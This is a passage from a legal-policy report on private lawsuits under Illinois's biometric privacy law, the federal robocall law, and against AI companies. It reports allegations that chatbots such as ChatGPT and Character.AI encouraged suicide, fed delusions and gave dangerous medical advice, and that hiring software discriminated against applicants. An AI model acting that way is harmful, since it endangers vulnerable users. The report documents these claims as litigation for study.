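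Harger's study comes from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group whose corporate partners have included Google and Amazon, both of which have been sued under BIPA. She searched a legal database in November 2022, found 677 filings in state and federal courts, and reported that 88 percent concerned workplace timekeeping. That share is probably too high. She calculated it before removing duplicates, such as cases listed twice because they had moved to federal court. After removing them, she still had 121 consumer cases, or 18 percent of the 677 filings, so timekeeping could have accounted for at most 82 percent.

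Even so, her conclusion that most suits came from the workplace is sound. Fensom and colleagues probably understate the workplace share because they left out state courts, where suits by local workers against local employers usually stay.

Harger's best-known figures come from eight settlements with consumers, in which law firms received an average of $11.5 million per firm per case and individuals received an average of $506. The lawyers typically received between 20 and 40 percent of each fund, so most of the money remained for class members and administrative costs. The averages are so far apart because they compare one firm's fee with one person's payment. The eight settlements came to just over $900 million, of which Facebook paid $650 million. None of them was about timekeeping, so the averages do not describe the workplace suits that make up most of her sample.

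The $506 is also a rough figure. It averages awards that ranged from $106 to $2,281, and for one settlement Harger had to assume how many people filed claims. Her criticism is stronger about people who received nothing. Only those who file a claim are paid, and the median claims rate in BIPA cases is 9 percent, according to court documents she cites. So in a typical settlement, more than nine out of ten people whose rights the company may have violated got no money, and they benefited only if the lawsuit changed what companies did.

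### What companies changed

Facebook's settlement, which a judge approved in February 2021, compensated Illinois users whose faces the company had analyzed to suggest names for people in photos. It also required Facebook to turn off face recognition for those users and delete their face data unless they consented. In November 2021 the company shut down the system worldwide and deleted the face data of more than a billion people.

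The lawsuit caused the changes for Illinois users, but its role in the worldwide shutdown is less clear. Facebook attributed the shutdown to public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators. It had also accepted a federal order in 2019 that restricted its use of face recognition, and it was facing intense criticism over other matters when it announced the shutdown. The $650 million settlement probably made the feature seem less worthwhile, but nobody outside the company knows whether Facebook would have kept it otherwise.

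Features that companies withhold only in certain places are better evidence, since public opinion and federal rules affect the whole country. Harger notes that Google disabled familiar-face recognition on its Nest cameras for Illinois residents. When Amazon's Ring introduced a similar feature for its doorbells in 2025, it left out Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon. Private suits cannot be the only deterrent, because only the attorney general can enforce the Texas law. Google had agreed that year to pay $1.375 billion under that law.

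Harger counts the missing camera feature as a loss to consumers. It is a loss for the camera's owner, but a doorbell also scans neighbors, children and delivery drivers, and no company can practically get written consent from everyone who comes to the door. BIPA protects those people by making the feature too risky to sell.

The clearest change in a company's conduct came from a lawsuit that sought no damages. Clearview AI had collected billions of photos from the internet so that its customers could identify strangers by their faces. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, sued in 2020 on behalf of organizations that included advocates for survivors of sexual violence. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed not to give most private companies anywhere in the United States access to its database. It also agreed not to serve any Illinois police department for five years, and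 to let Illinois residents block searches for their faces.

Clearview said the settlement did not require it to change its business. That was largely true only because it had stopped selling to private companies in 2020, while already facing BIPA suits. The settlement prevents it from resuming those sales. Clearview can still sell to federal agencies and to police in other states.

A separate class action against Clearview led to a financial settlement instead. The company could not afford a large payment, so it agreed to one worth 23 percent of its value, or about $51.75 million, which a federal judge approved in 2025. Squire Patton Boggs puts the class at 65,000 to 125,000 people, which works out to roughly $400 to $800 each before lawyers' fees. More than 20 attorneys general had objected, partly because the deal did little to restrict what Clearview does. The deal also gave the people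 who sued over their privacy a financial interest in Clearview's growth.

There is less evidence about employers. Cothron alleged that White Castle first asked for her consent in 2018, ten years after the act required it. Workers had begun to sue over time clocks by then, so the company may have feared a lawsuit, but the timing alone cannot prove it. John Ochoa, a defense lawyer, told Legal Newsline that BIPA suits were slowing because lawyers "are running out of people to sue". That could mean that most employers now obtain consent, or that plaintiffs have already sued most of those that did not. Both large studies counted lawsuits and did not measure compliance, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

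### Did lower damages reduce the number of suits?

By Duane Morris's count, plaintiffs filed 362 BIPA suits in 2022, 417 in 2023 and 427 in 2024, the year of the amendment. In 2025 they filed 150, a drop of 65 percent. Squire Patton Boggs, another defense firm, counted "at least 100" class actions that year. Duane Morris has not yet published its total for 2026, but plaintiffs have continued to file suits. *Walmart sued over alleged voiceprint collection from customer calls* (Kimery, 2026) describes one filed in August, and another concerns photos that users upload to the chatbot Grok.

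The amendment probably explains much of the drop in suits, which came the year after it cut the possible damages. Both the drop and the change in the types of defendants fit the lawyer's calculation in the warehouse example. Gerald Maatman of Duane Morris told Legal Newsline that lawyers now prefer classes of more than 1,000 people because smaller cases no longer pay as well. Three suits accuse the Chicago Cubs and their security contractors of scanning fans' faces at Wrigley Field, which draws nearly 3 million visitors a season. The Cubs deny using the technology.

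But the amendment may not explain the whole drop in lawsuits. Plaintiffs filed only 13 suits in federal court in the first quarter of 2024, months before the amendment and about half as many as a year earlier, according to Biometric Update's *BIPA filings in federal court down* (2024), although the record total for 2024 suggests that they may have preferred state courts. Maatman and Riley also describe lawyers turning to a California wiretapping law that offers $5,000 per violation and applies to almost any website that tracks its visitors. If so, part of the drop in Illinois reflects a more profitable opportunity in California, and the amendment may have moved some lawsuits there as well as preventing others.

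Some claims have also moved from the courts to private arbitration, which many companies require customers or workers to use for disputes. The company usually pays a fee for each case. Law firms can file thousands of nearly identical claims at once, so that the fees alone may cost the company millions of dollars. Squire Patton Boggs reports that law firms were regularly filing BIPA claims this way by 2025. Counts of lawsuits do not include these arbitration claims.

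The timing raises a further doubt. Throughout 2025, most federal judges who had considered the amendment had ruled that it did not cover older conduct. Under that reading, a worker who sued that year over scans from 2023 could still have claimed damages for each scan, yet filings had already fallen. Lawyers may have expected the appeals court to disagree with those judges, or may have known that defendants seldom paid anything close to the per-scan amount.

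Settlements fell less than filings, from more than $206 million in 2024 to $136.6 million in 2025, according to Duane Morris figures reported by Legal Newsline (2026). The firm had earlier put the 2024 total at $139.1 million, which would mean almost no decline. Many of the 2025 payments resolved suits filed before the amendment, so the amendment's full effect on settlements may take several more years to appear.

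## What happened when individuals could sue over unwanted calls?

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), a federal law from 1991, lets people who receive certain unwanted calls sue for a fixed sum per call. Like Illinois's biometric law, it does not require them to prove a financial loss. But state attorneys general can also sue under it, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks, writes the detailed rules and can fine callers. Private plaintiffs now file more than 2,500 cases a year, mostly against companies that are easy to identify. Americans still receive tens of billions of automated calls a year, many from fraudsters whom private plaintiffs cannot find.

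### What the law bans, and why lawyers file class actions

Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), a company needs a person's consent before it calls her cell phone with an artificial or prerecorded voice, or her home phone with a recorded sales pitch. Rules under the act also forbid sales calls to numbers on the National Do Not Call Registry. The act restricts automatic dialing systems too, but in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) the Supreme Court defined these so narrowly that the restriction doesn't cover most modern dialing software. Plaintiffs' lawyers have since concentrated on recorded messages and the registry, according to defense lawyers interviewed in Troutman Pepper Locke's *TCPA Risk Reloaded*.

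A plaintiff can recover $500 for each unlawful call, and a judge can triple that to $1,500 if the company broke the law knowingly or wilfully. For calls to a number on the Do Not Call Registry, the award is up to $500 per call before any tripling, and the plaintiff must have received at least two calls from the same company within a year. Standing is less of an obstacle than it was in *TransUnion*, because most federal courts treat an unwanted call as an invasion of privacy, a harm courts have long recognised.

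The act does not make a losing company pay the plaintiff's lawyer, so a suit is usually worth a lawyer's time only if it covers a whole class. If a lender left three recorded messages for each of 10,000 people, a lawyer who won and took 25 percent of the damages would earn at most $1,125 from a single client, but at least $3.75 million from a class of all 10,000.

*NUMBERS DON'T LIE* (2025), published in National Law Review by Troutman Amin, a law firm that defends companies in Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) cases, reports that 76.4 percent of TCPA suits in the first ten months of 2025 were class actions. The share was 4.7 percent under the federal debt collection law and 1.3 percent under the credit reporting law, both of which make a losing company pay the plaintiff's lawyers. Fees probably don't explain the whole difference, because the debt collection law also limits what a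 class can win to $500,000 or 1 percent of the company's net worth, whichever is less, and the TCPA has no such limit.

Occasionally one person receives enough calls to justify an individual suit. Levine (2026), in *DoorDash Sued Over ‘Is Your Store Open?’ Robocalls*, describes a complaint alleging that the delivery company made at least 856 automated calls to the cell phone of someone who did not run a store, and continued after promising in writing to stop. The plaintiff could recover $428,000 if a court found every call unlawful, or nearly $1.3 million if DoorDash acted knowingly, but has proposed a class action anyway.

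Judges often refuse to let a TCPA suit proceed as a class action. They refused in fewer than 30 percent of their rulings on the question in 2023, 63 percent in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2026). Consent is a common difficulty because some of the people called may have agreed to the calls. In a California case summarized in Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2025), a man who had received seven calls about refinancing could not represent other recipients because his evidence about consent was only circumstantial.

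### How many suits people have filed

Most published counts of these lawsuits come from WebRecon, a company that tracks consumer lawsuits for businesses. Law firms that defend those businesses publish its figures. CompliancePoint, which sells compliance services to telemarketers, published its own count in *TCPA LITIGATION TRENDS* (2026). The two sets of counts are fairly close for 2023 and 2025 but not for 2024.

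| Year | WebRecon | CompliancePoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 1,670 | 1,506 |
| 2024 | 2,788 | 1,641 |
| 2025 | 2,810 | 2,628 |

WebRecon's count shows the surge in 2024 and filings levelling off afterwards, while CompliancePoint's shows filings rising 9 percent in 2024 and 60 percent in 2025. Almost all of the discrepancy comes from November 2024. WebRecon's 2025 total was 56.6 percent ahead of the previous year's through October, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *October 2025 Consumer Litigation Filings* (2025), but 0.4 percent behind through November, according to the same blog's *November 2025 Consumer Litigation Filings* (2025). For the lead to disappear in one month, WebRecon must have recorded about 1,090 suits in November 2024, compared with about 150 in a normal month that year.

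The November 2024 figure of around 1,000 class actions looks like an error or a mass filing of near-identical cases, because TCPAWorld's *APRIL TCPA FILINGS OFF THE CHART*, a post on Troutman Amin's blog, called the 255 filed in April 2026 the highest monthly total ever. In the first ten months of each year, which exclude the November figure, plaintiffs filed 760 class actions in 2023 and 915 in 2024, according to TCPAWorld's *INTENSE* (2024), and 1,807 in 2025, according to its *TCPA AVALANCHE* (2025). The main surge therefore came in 2025. Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High* reports that Lex Machina, a legal analytics company, also found that federal consumer protection suits reached a ten-year high that year, partly because of telemarketing disputes.

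Plaintiffs filed more class actions in early 2026 than a year earlier, with 856 from January to April compared with 691 in the same months of 2025. In July they filed 108, down from 198 a year earlier, which reduced the year-to-date increase to 9.7 percent, according to TCPAWorld's *WOAH TCPA CLASS ACTIONS DOWN MASSIVELY IN JULY* (2026). The post suggests several causes, including confusion over whether the registry rules cover text messages and the ill health of one plaintiffs' lawyer, but offers no evidence for any of them. TCPA filings fell again in September, though the total for the year was still ahead of 2025, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor.

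### Do a few professionals drive the litigation?

Companies complain that professional plaintiffs collect unwanted calls to sue over them, and some people have done this. In *Stoops v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2016), a woman had bought at least 35 cell phones to attract calls meant for other people. A federal judge dismissed her case, ruling that calls she had sought out did not injure her.

CompliancePoint's figures partly support the complaint about repeat plaintiffs. In 2025, 397 people filed more than one suit under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. They made up 24.7 percent of plaintiffs but brought 54 percent of the cases, an average of 3.6 each. The most active plaintiff filed 52.

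The 25 most active plaintiffs brought 14.6 percent of the cases in 2025, down from 22 percent in 2023, so a small group did not file most of the suits. More than half of the 397 repeat plaintiffs filed exactly two suits, which is not surprising when many people get illegal calls from more than one company. About 85 percent of plaintiffs in 2025 were new, although CompliancePoint's records appear to start in 2023, so some may have sued before then. The widely reported figure that 44 percent of plaintiffs in December 2025 had sued before comes from Shipkevich PLLC's *December 2025 Litigation Update* and also covers debt collection and credit reporting suits.

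The cases are more concentrated among lawyers than among plaintiffs. One firm, Gerald Lane's, filed 45 cases in 2024 and 530 in 2025, nearly all of them in California. That increase of 485 was about half the national increase of 987. CompliancePoint says the five most active firms brought 45 percent of the cases, but it counts everyone who sued without a lawyer as a single firm. Excluding those people, the top five firms brought about 38 percent.

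A few law firms account for much of the recent growth, while the plaintiffs are numerous and mostly new. One would expect this without fee-shifting, since a firm that has learned to bring one class action profitably can repeat it with other clients. This pattern does not mean that the suits lack merit, since a person who sues ten companies may have received illegal calls from all ten. The filing counts do not record who won.

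Repeat plaintiffs may also deter telemarketers less than one would expect from the number of such plaintiffs. CompliancePoint advises telemarketers to buy lists of frequent plaintiffs and avoid calling anyone on them. A company that removes 400 likely plaintiffs from its call list greatly reduces its legal risk and can keep calling everyone else without consent.

### Who gets sued, and whether the calls stopped

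Nearly two-thirds of the cases in 2025 were against financial companies, retailers and insurers. These companies have assets, and a customer can usually tell who called. They can also be liable for calls that a contractor made on their behalf. Otherwise, a company could leave its illegal calls to small contractors that have no money. In *Krakauer v. Dish Network*, a class of about 18,000 people sued the satellite television company over more than 51,000 calls by one of its dealers to numbers on the registry. A jury awarded $400 per call in 2017, and the judge tripled it because Dish had known about the dealer's practices and done little about them, for a total of about $61 million.

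Fraudsters who pretend to be a bank or the tax office are much harder to sue. Many call from abroad and display a false number, so the recipient does not know who they are. Even if she found out, she probably could not collect any money, so a lawyer paid from the winnings has no reason to take the case.

YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, estimates the number of robocalls in the United States from the calls its users receive. It estimated about 55 billion in 2023 and 53 billion in 2024, roughly half of them lawful calls such as appointment reminders. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, used YouMail's data to count only scam and telemarketing calls. These averaged about 2.5 billion a month in the first nine months of 2025, up from 2.1 billion a year earlier. Class actions roughly doubled in the same period, so the additional suits did not immediately reduce unwanted calls.

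Lawsuits may still have prevented some calls, because nobody knows how many calls companies would have made without the threat of a suit. Robocall complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, did fall from 3.4 million in the 2021 fiscal year to 1.1 million in 2024. But this was before the main surge in lawsuits, and better call blocking may explain part of the drop.

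The effect on the companies that plaintiffs do sue is also uncertain. CompliancePoint found 80 companies that faced TCPA suits in each of the three years from 2023 to 2025, about half of them in financial services. Some of the later suits may be about calls made before the first one, because a large lender makes many calls and plaintiffs have four years to sue. The strongest sign that the law influences ordinary businesses is the market for compliance advice. A company would not pay to check its call lists against the registry if it expected no consequences for ignoring the registry.

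### What public enforcers do about illegal callers

The FCC has imposed large fines on illegal callers and collected very little. In 2019 *The Wall Street Journal* found that the agency had ordered robocallers to pay $208 million since 2015 and had received $6,790. The FCC cannot sue to collect fines and has to refer unpaid ones to the Justice Department. In 2023 it announced a record fine of nearly $300 million against a network that had made more than five billion calls in three months, many of them about car warranties.

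The FCC's orders to telephone companies have done more. In July 2022, a year before that fine, the FCC told carriers to stop transmitting the network's calls. The agency says car warranty robocalls then fell by 99 percent. But YouMail's estimate for all robocalls hardly changed between 2021 and 2022, so other callers may have made up the difference. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies from a database of voice providers, so other carriers must refuse their calls.

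Attorneys general have also sued carriers. In 2023, the attorneys general of 48 states and the District of Columbia jointly sued Avid Telecom, an Arizona provider, alleging that it had carried or attempted to carry more than 24 billion calls, including 7.5 billion to numbers on the Do Not Call Registry. A carrier has an address and needs access to other companies' networks, so a court order against it can stop many anonymous callers at once. Individuals can seldom sue carriers successfully, because a carrier is generally not liable under the TCPA unless it was closely involved in making the calls.

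### AI voices and the FCC's loss of authority

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The following month the FCC ruled unanimously that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the TCPA, so a company needs consent to use one, even if the software can hold a conversation. The FCC later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million for disguising their origin, and the carrier that transmitted them agreed to pay $1 million.

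Plaintiffs have begun to sue companies over AI callers. *Allstate Sued Over AI-Voice Insurance Sales Calls* (Levine, 2026) describes two class actions from November 2026 alleging that the insurer and companies calling for it used artificial or prerecorded voices without consent. Another proposed class action, in Texas, accuses a law firm and its affiliates of using AI-generated calls to find clients for mass injury lawsuits, according to Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls*. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. The defendants are again businesses that a recipient can identify. AI also makes calls cheaper for fraudsters, but these suits are unlikely to reach them.

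Courts no longer have to accept the FCC's reading of the act. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson Corp.* (2025), a medical practice sued over unsolicited faxes. While the case was pending, the FCC decided that the ban did not cover faxes received through an online service. The trial judge felt bound by that decision and removed those recipients from the class. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that trial judges must interpret the act for themselves, giving the agency's view only "appropriate respect". Justice Kagan wrote in dissent that Congress had set a deadline for challenging such orders so that companies and the public could rely on them.

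The ruling on AI voices will probably survive this change, because the act itself refers to an "artificial or prerecorded voice" and a computer-generated voice seems clearly artificial. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a human caller who uses software to change her accent, or a recording that a person controls by pressing buttons. Judges in different parts of the country could now disagree, and the FCC cannot settle the matter with a ruling.

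Courts' freedom to disagree with the FCC helped the plaintiff in *McLaughlin* but has since hurt others. The FCC interprets the registry rules as covering text messages as well as calls, but a federal judge in Florida declined to follow that interpretation in 2025. In July 2026 a federal appeals court held unanimously in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services* that a text is not a "telephone call" under the provision that lets individuals sue over the registry, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. People in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin therefore cannot bring a registry claim in federal court if they received only texts. Their attorneys general may still be able to sue over texts, because the clause that authorizes state suits covers "telephone calls or other transmissions".

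## What are individuals suing AI companies over?

Individuals have sued AI companies mainly over deaths and mental breakdowns, rejected job applications, and recordings made without consent. The leading cases rely on older laws, such as product liability and negligence, rather than on the new AI statutes. Lawsuits have progressed furthest where a known person has suffered a visible injury. Suing over a safety failure is much harder when it has not yet hurt anyone or the company has kept it secret.

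| Legal basis | Leading case | Allegation | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability and negligence | *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A companion chatbot contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | Settlement announced January 2026 |
| Product liability and negligence | *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* | ChatGPT encouraged suicide and delusions | Undecided on December 1, 2026 |
| Discrimination | *Mobley v. Workday* | Hiring software rejected applicants because of age, race, sex or disability | Most claims survived a June 2026 ruling |
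| Credit reporting | *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* | A company scored job applicants in secret | Filed January 2026 |
| Wiretapping | *Brewer v. Otter.ai* | An AI note-taker recorded someone who had not agreed | Filed August 2025 |
| Biometric privacy | *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI* | An AI note-taker collected voiceprints | Filed December 2025 |
| Defamation | *Walters v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |

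### Is a chatbot a defective product?

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself at 14 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. In October 2024 she sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had supported the company.

Her product liability claims mattered most. To prove negligence, a plaintiff must show that a company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, the plaintiff only has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, even if the company was careful. But courts developed this rule for physical goods and have refused to extend it to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that a publisher was not liable to two people who needed liver transplants after relying on its encyclopedia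 of mushrooms.

Character Technologies argued that its chatbots' words were protected speech, which users had a right to receive. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. The title of *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) overstates her ruling, because she left open whether the output might later count as speech. She also kept Google and the founders in the case. According to Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represented Garcia, the judge found it enough at that stage to allege that Google had substantially assisted Character.AI and knew of the dangers.

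A chatbot's design will be difficult to separate from its words. Zane Shamblin, 23, told ChatGPT on the morning of his death that it was time to end his life, and it replied with an affectionate farewell, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). His parents can argue that the defect is the system's failure to end such a conversation, but OpenAI can answer that they are suing over what ChatGPT said.

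AI companies have a weaker defense in Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. A chatbot's maker generates the text with its own model, so it is harder to argue that the words came from someone else. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this in 2023, during oral argument in a case about YouTube. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss the case, but OpenAI has raised it as one of its defenses in a similar suit.

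In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. As a result, no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it. Character.AI had already barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. The lawsuits probably contributed to that decision, but the company was also under pressure from regulators and Congress.

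### The cases against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* accuses the company of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and a violation of California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). In California, a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Alternatively, she can show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This second test favors plaintiffs who cannot inspect the model, since the company has to justify its design.

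Other families then sued, including Shamblin's parents, who blame the GPT-4o version of ChatGPT, according to *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm McGuireWoods. In February 2026, a California court put twelve such cases before one San Francisco judge, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Unlike members of a class action, each plaintiff keeps a separate claim and can win a different amount. The judge can still decide shared questions for all the cases at once, such as whether ChatGPT counts as a product.

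Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more suits in San Francisco in October 2026. One is for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His father told KQED that "flourishing" or its Greek equivalent appeared 32 times in three of his son's ChatGPT sessions, and that the chatbot persuaded the boy that someone of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026). Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, are recovering from psychosis that they allege ChatGPT caused (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

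Some plaintiffs complain of bad medical advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* covers a man who blames ChatGPT for his delay in seeking treatment before a blood clot reached his lungs. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over a schedule ChatGPT drew up for reducing her anti-seizure medication. They argue that ChatGPT was practicing medicine without a license, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

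Other suits involve victims who never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced Soelberg's paranoid belief that she was a threat, Fortune (2025) reported. Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to halt a second suit over the same deaths, in federal court, because the state case might not resolve every claim, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame.

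SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, has had little bearing on the best-known cases. It took effect on January 1, 2026, after Setzer, Raine, Shamblin and Adams had died. Tech Justice Law's summary of its October 2026 suits does not mention SB 243, and lists product liability, negligence, wrongful death and encouragement of suicide among the claims. The law's damages of $1,000 per violation add little for a family that can win millions for a death. The law could still help such a family prove negligence, because California presumes a company negligent if it breaks a safety law and the breach causes the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. SB 243 may matter most to users whose injuries are too small to support an ordinary lawsuit.

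### Proving that the chatbot caused the harm

In California, a company can be liable if its conduct was a substantial factor in causing an injury, even if there were other causes. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), it says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he reported years of earlier suicidal thoughts. The family can answer that a user with that history was the kind who needed a safer product.

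A death soon after a troubling conversation with a chatbot is weak evidence that the chatbot caused it. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would have died whatever ChatGPT wrote, so plaintiffs need evidence about the person who died. The Habib family may have a stronger case on this point because Tech Justice Law reports that their relative had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death.

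Causation is harder to prove when a user attacks someone else. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the accused gunman, according to AI Law Wiki's *News May 12 2026* (2026). OpenAI has responded to a suit over the shooting by arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts accept that argument, bystanders will have a much weaker claim than users.

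Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT told a journalist that he stood accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 (Thyagarajan, 2025, *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*). Walters lost because he could not show that anyone had been misled, since the journalist checked the claim and did not publish the story. The case would be different if an employer believed a similar falsehood and rejected an applicant because of it.

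### What Character.AI's bankruptcy means for claimants

In October 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts. The filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company. Anyone who says its chatbots injured them must now submit a claim to the bankruptcy court, and will usually be paid only after secured lenders and the lawyers running the bankruptcy. A trial court can still decide how much a death claim is worth, but winning there does not give a family higher priority for payment.

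Character.AI may not have much to divide among its creditors. It had more than $50 million in debt and a $20 million opening bid from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In early December, the company announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. If all of that went to $50 million of equally ranked debts, each creditor would get about 64 cents on the dollar. Bankruptcy costs and further injury claims would reduce that share, though liability insurance might provide more money. A buyer in such a sale usually takes the business free of claims over past harm.

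Families who settled in January are safe if they have already received their money. Those the company still owes may have to wait with its other creditors. New claimants are more likely to collect from Google, because the bankruptcy does not ordinarily halt suits against other defendants. They would have to prove that Google shared responsibility, which no jury decided in Garcia's case.

It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy. Law360 reports that the company blamed high development costs, while CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) also mentions its legal troubles. Either way, the prospect of damages has less influence on a startup that may run out of money before a verdict than on a company like Google.

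### Hiring software

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday and was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed in 2024 on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. One suit against a supplier can cover applicants to many employers, even if no single employer rejected enough people to justify a separate suit.

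In May 2025 Lin conditionally allowed the age discrimination claim to go forward as a collective action, which covers only people who choose to join. In June 2026 she ruled that California's discrimination law can apply to Workday even when the applicants it screens and the jobs are outside the state, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She also allowed a claim that the software rejects disabled people by relying on signs of illness such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies all the allegations and says its software considers only qualifications.

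The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a class action that AI Law Wiki lists among its consumer protection cases, allege that Eightfold gathers information about job applicants and scores their likely success. If those scores are "consumer reports" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applicants have a right to see them and correct mistakes. The plaintiffs do not have to prove discrimination, and the Act's statutory damages would give lawyers a financial reason to represent a large class.

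If these plaintiffs have to sue in federal court, *TransUnion* could help some of them and hurt others. Eightfold allegedly sends its scores to employers, so an applicant with a false score resembles the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion sent out. Someone with an accurate score who never received a copy would have more trouble showing an injury.

More than 80 percent of US employers use AI in hiring, according to surveys that Claims Journal cites, but few applicants have sued. Experts told the publication that many applicants do not know an employer used AI, and that such cases are complex. Even applicants who know that software screened them seldom know how it treated others.

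### Recordings, voiceprints and children's data

AI note-takers join online meetings and transcribe them. Justin Brewer, who was not an Otter.ai customer, alleges that the company's note-taker recorded him on a Zoom call without his consent and that the company used the recording to train its AI. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording, and a plaintiff can claim $5,000 per violation.

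These cases often depend on whether the software counts as the business's own recording device or as an outsider listening in. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people sued over a Google system that transcribed their calls to other companies' customer service lines. Judge Lin let the case proceed because Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it did. Some other judges have required evidence that the supplier used them. Lin's test makes it easier to sue, since callers cannot know what happens to a recording.

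In *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI*, an Illinois woman alleges that another AI note-taker made a voiceprint of her speech in a meeting without the written consent the state's biometric law (BIPA) requires. Families have also sued over training data. In October 2026, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action against OpenAI over how it acquired children's data, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

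### Arbitration and access to evidence

Many AI companies' terms of use require customers to take disputes to private arbitration and forbid class actions. A mother suing Character Technologies told a Senate committee in September 2025 that the company had sought arbitration and argued that her teenage son had agreed to cap its liability at $100. Minors can often cancel contracts, and people who never used the product, such as Suzanne Adams or someone an AI note-taker recorded, never accepted the terms. Adult customers with small losses are therefore the most likely to be kept out of court.

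An arbitration clause may not protect a company's business partners either. ChatGPT users sued Microsoft over its cloud computing deal with OpenAI, and a federal judge refused to send their claims to arbitration, though he dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

Plaintiffs in chatbot cases often start with unusually good evidence, because the conversations are in the user's account. Relatives of someone a user killed may not have that access, and Adams's estate alleged that OpenAI had refused to hand over Soelberg's full chat history. Once a case is under way, plaintiffs can demand internal documents and test results. In 2025 Lin ordered Workday to identify customers that had used certain AI features, which applicants could not have discovered themselves. Companies can also demand information from plaintiffs.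 The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of people who attended their son's memorial. Documents often stay confidential, and a settlement can end a case before the public sees them.

### Dangers that have not yet caused harm

*TransUnion* generally rules out damages in federal court for a danger that has not yet caused harm. If an AI model hacks a website, the website's owner can sue for the damage, but other people who fear a worse attack usually cannot.

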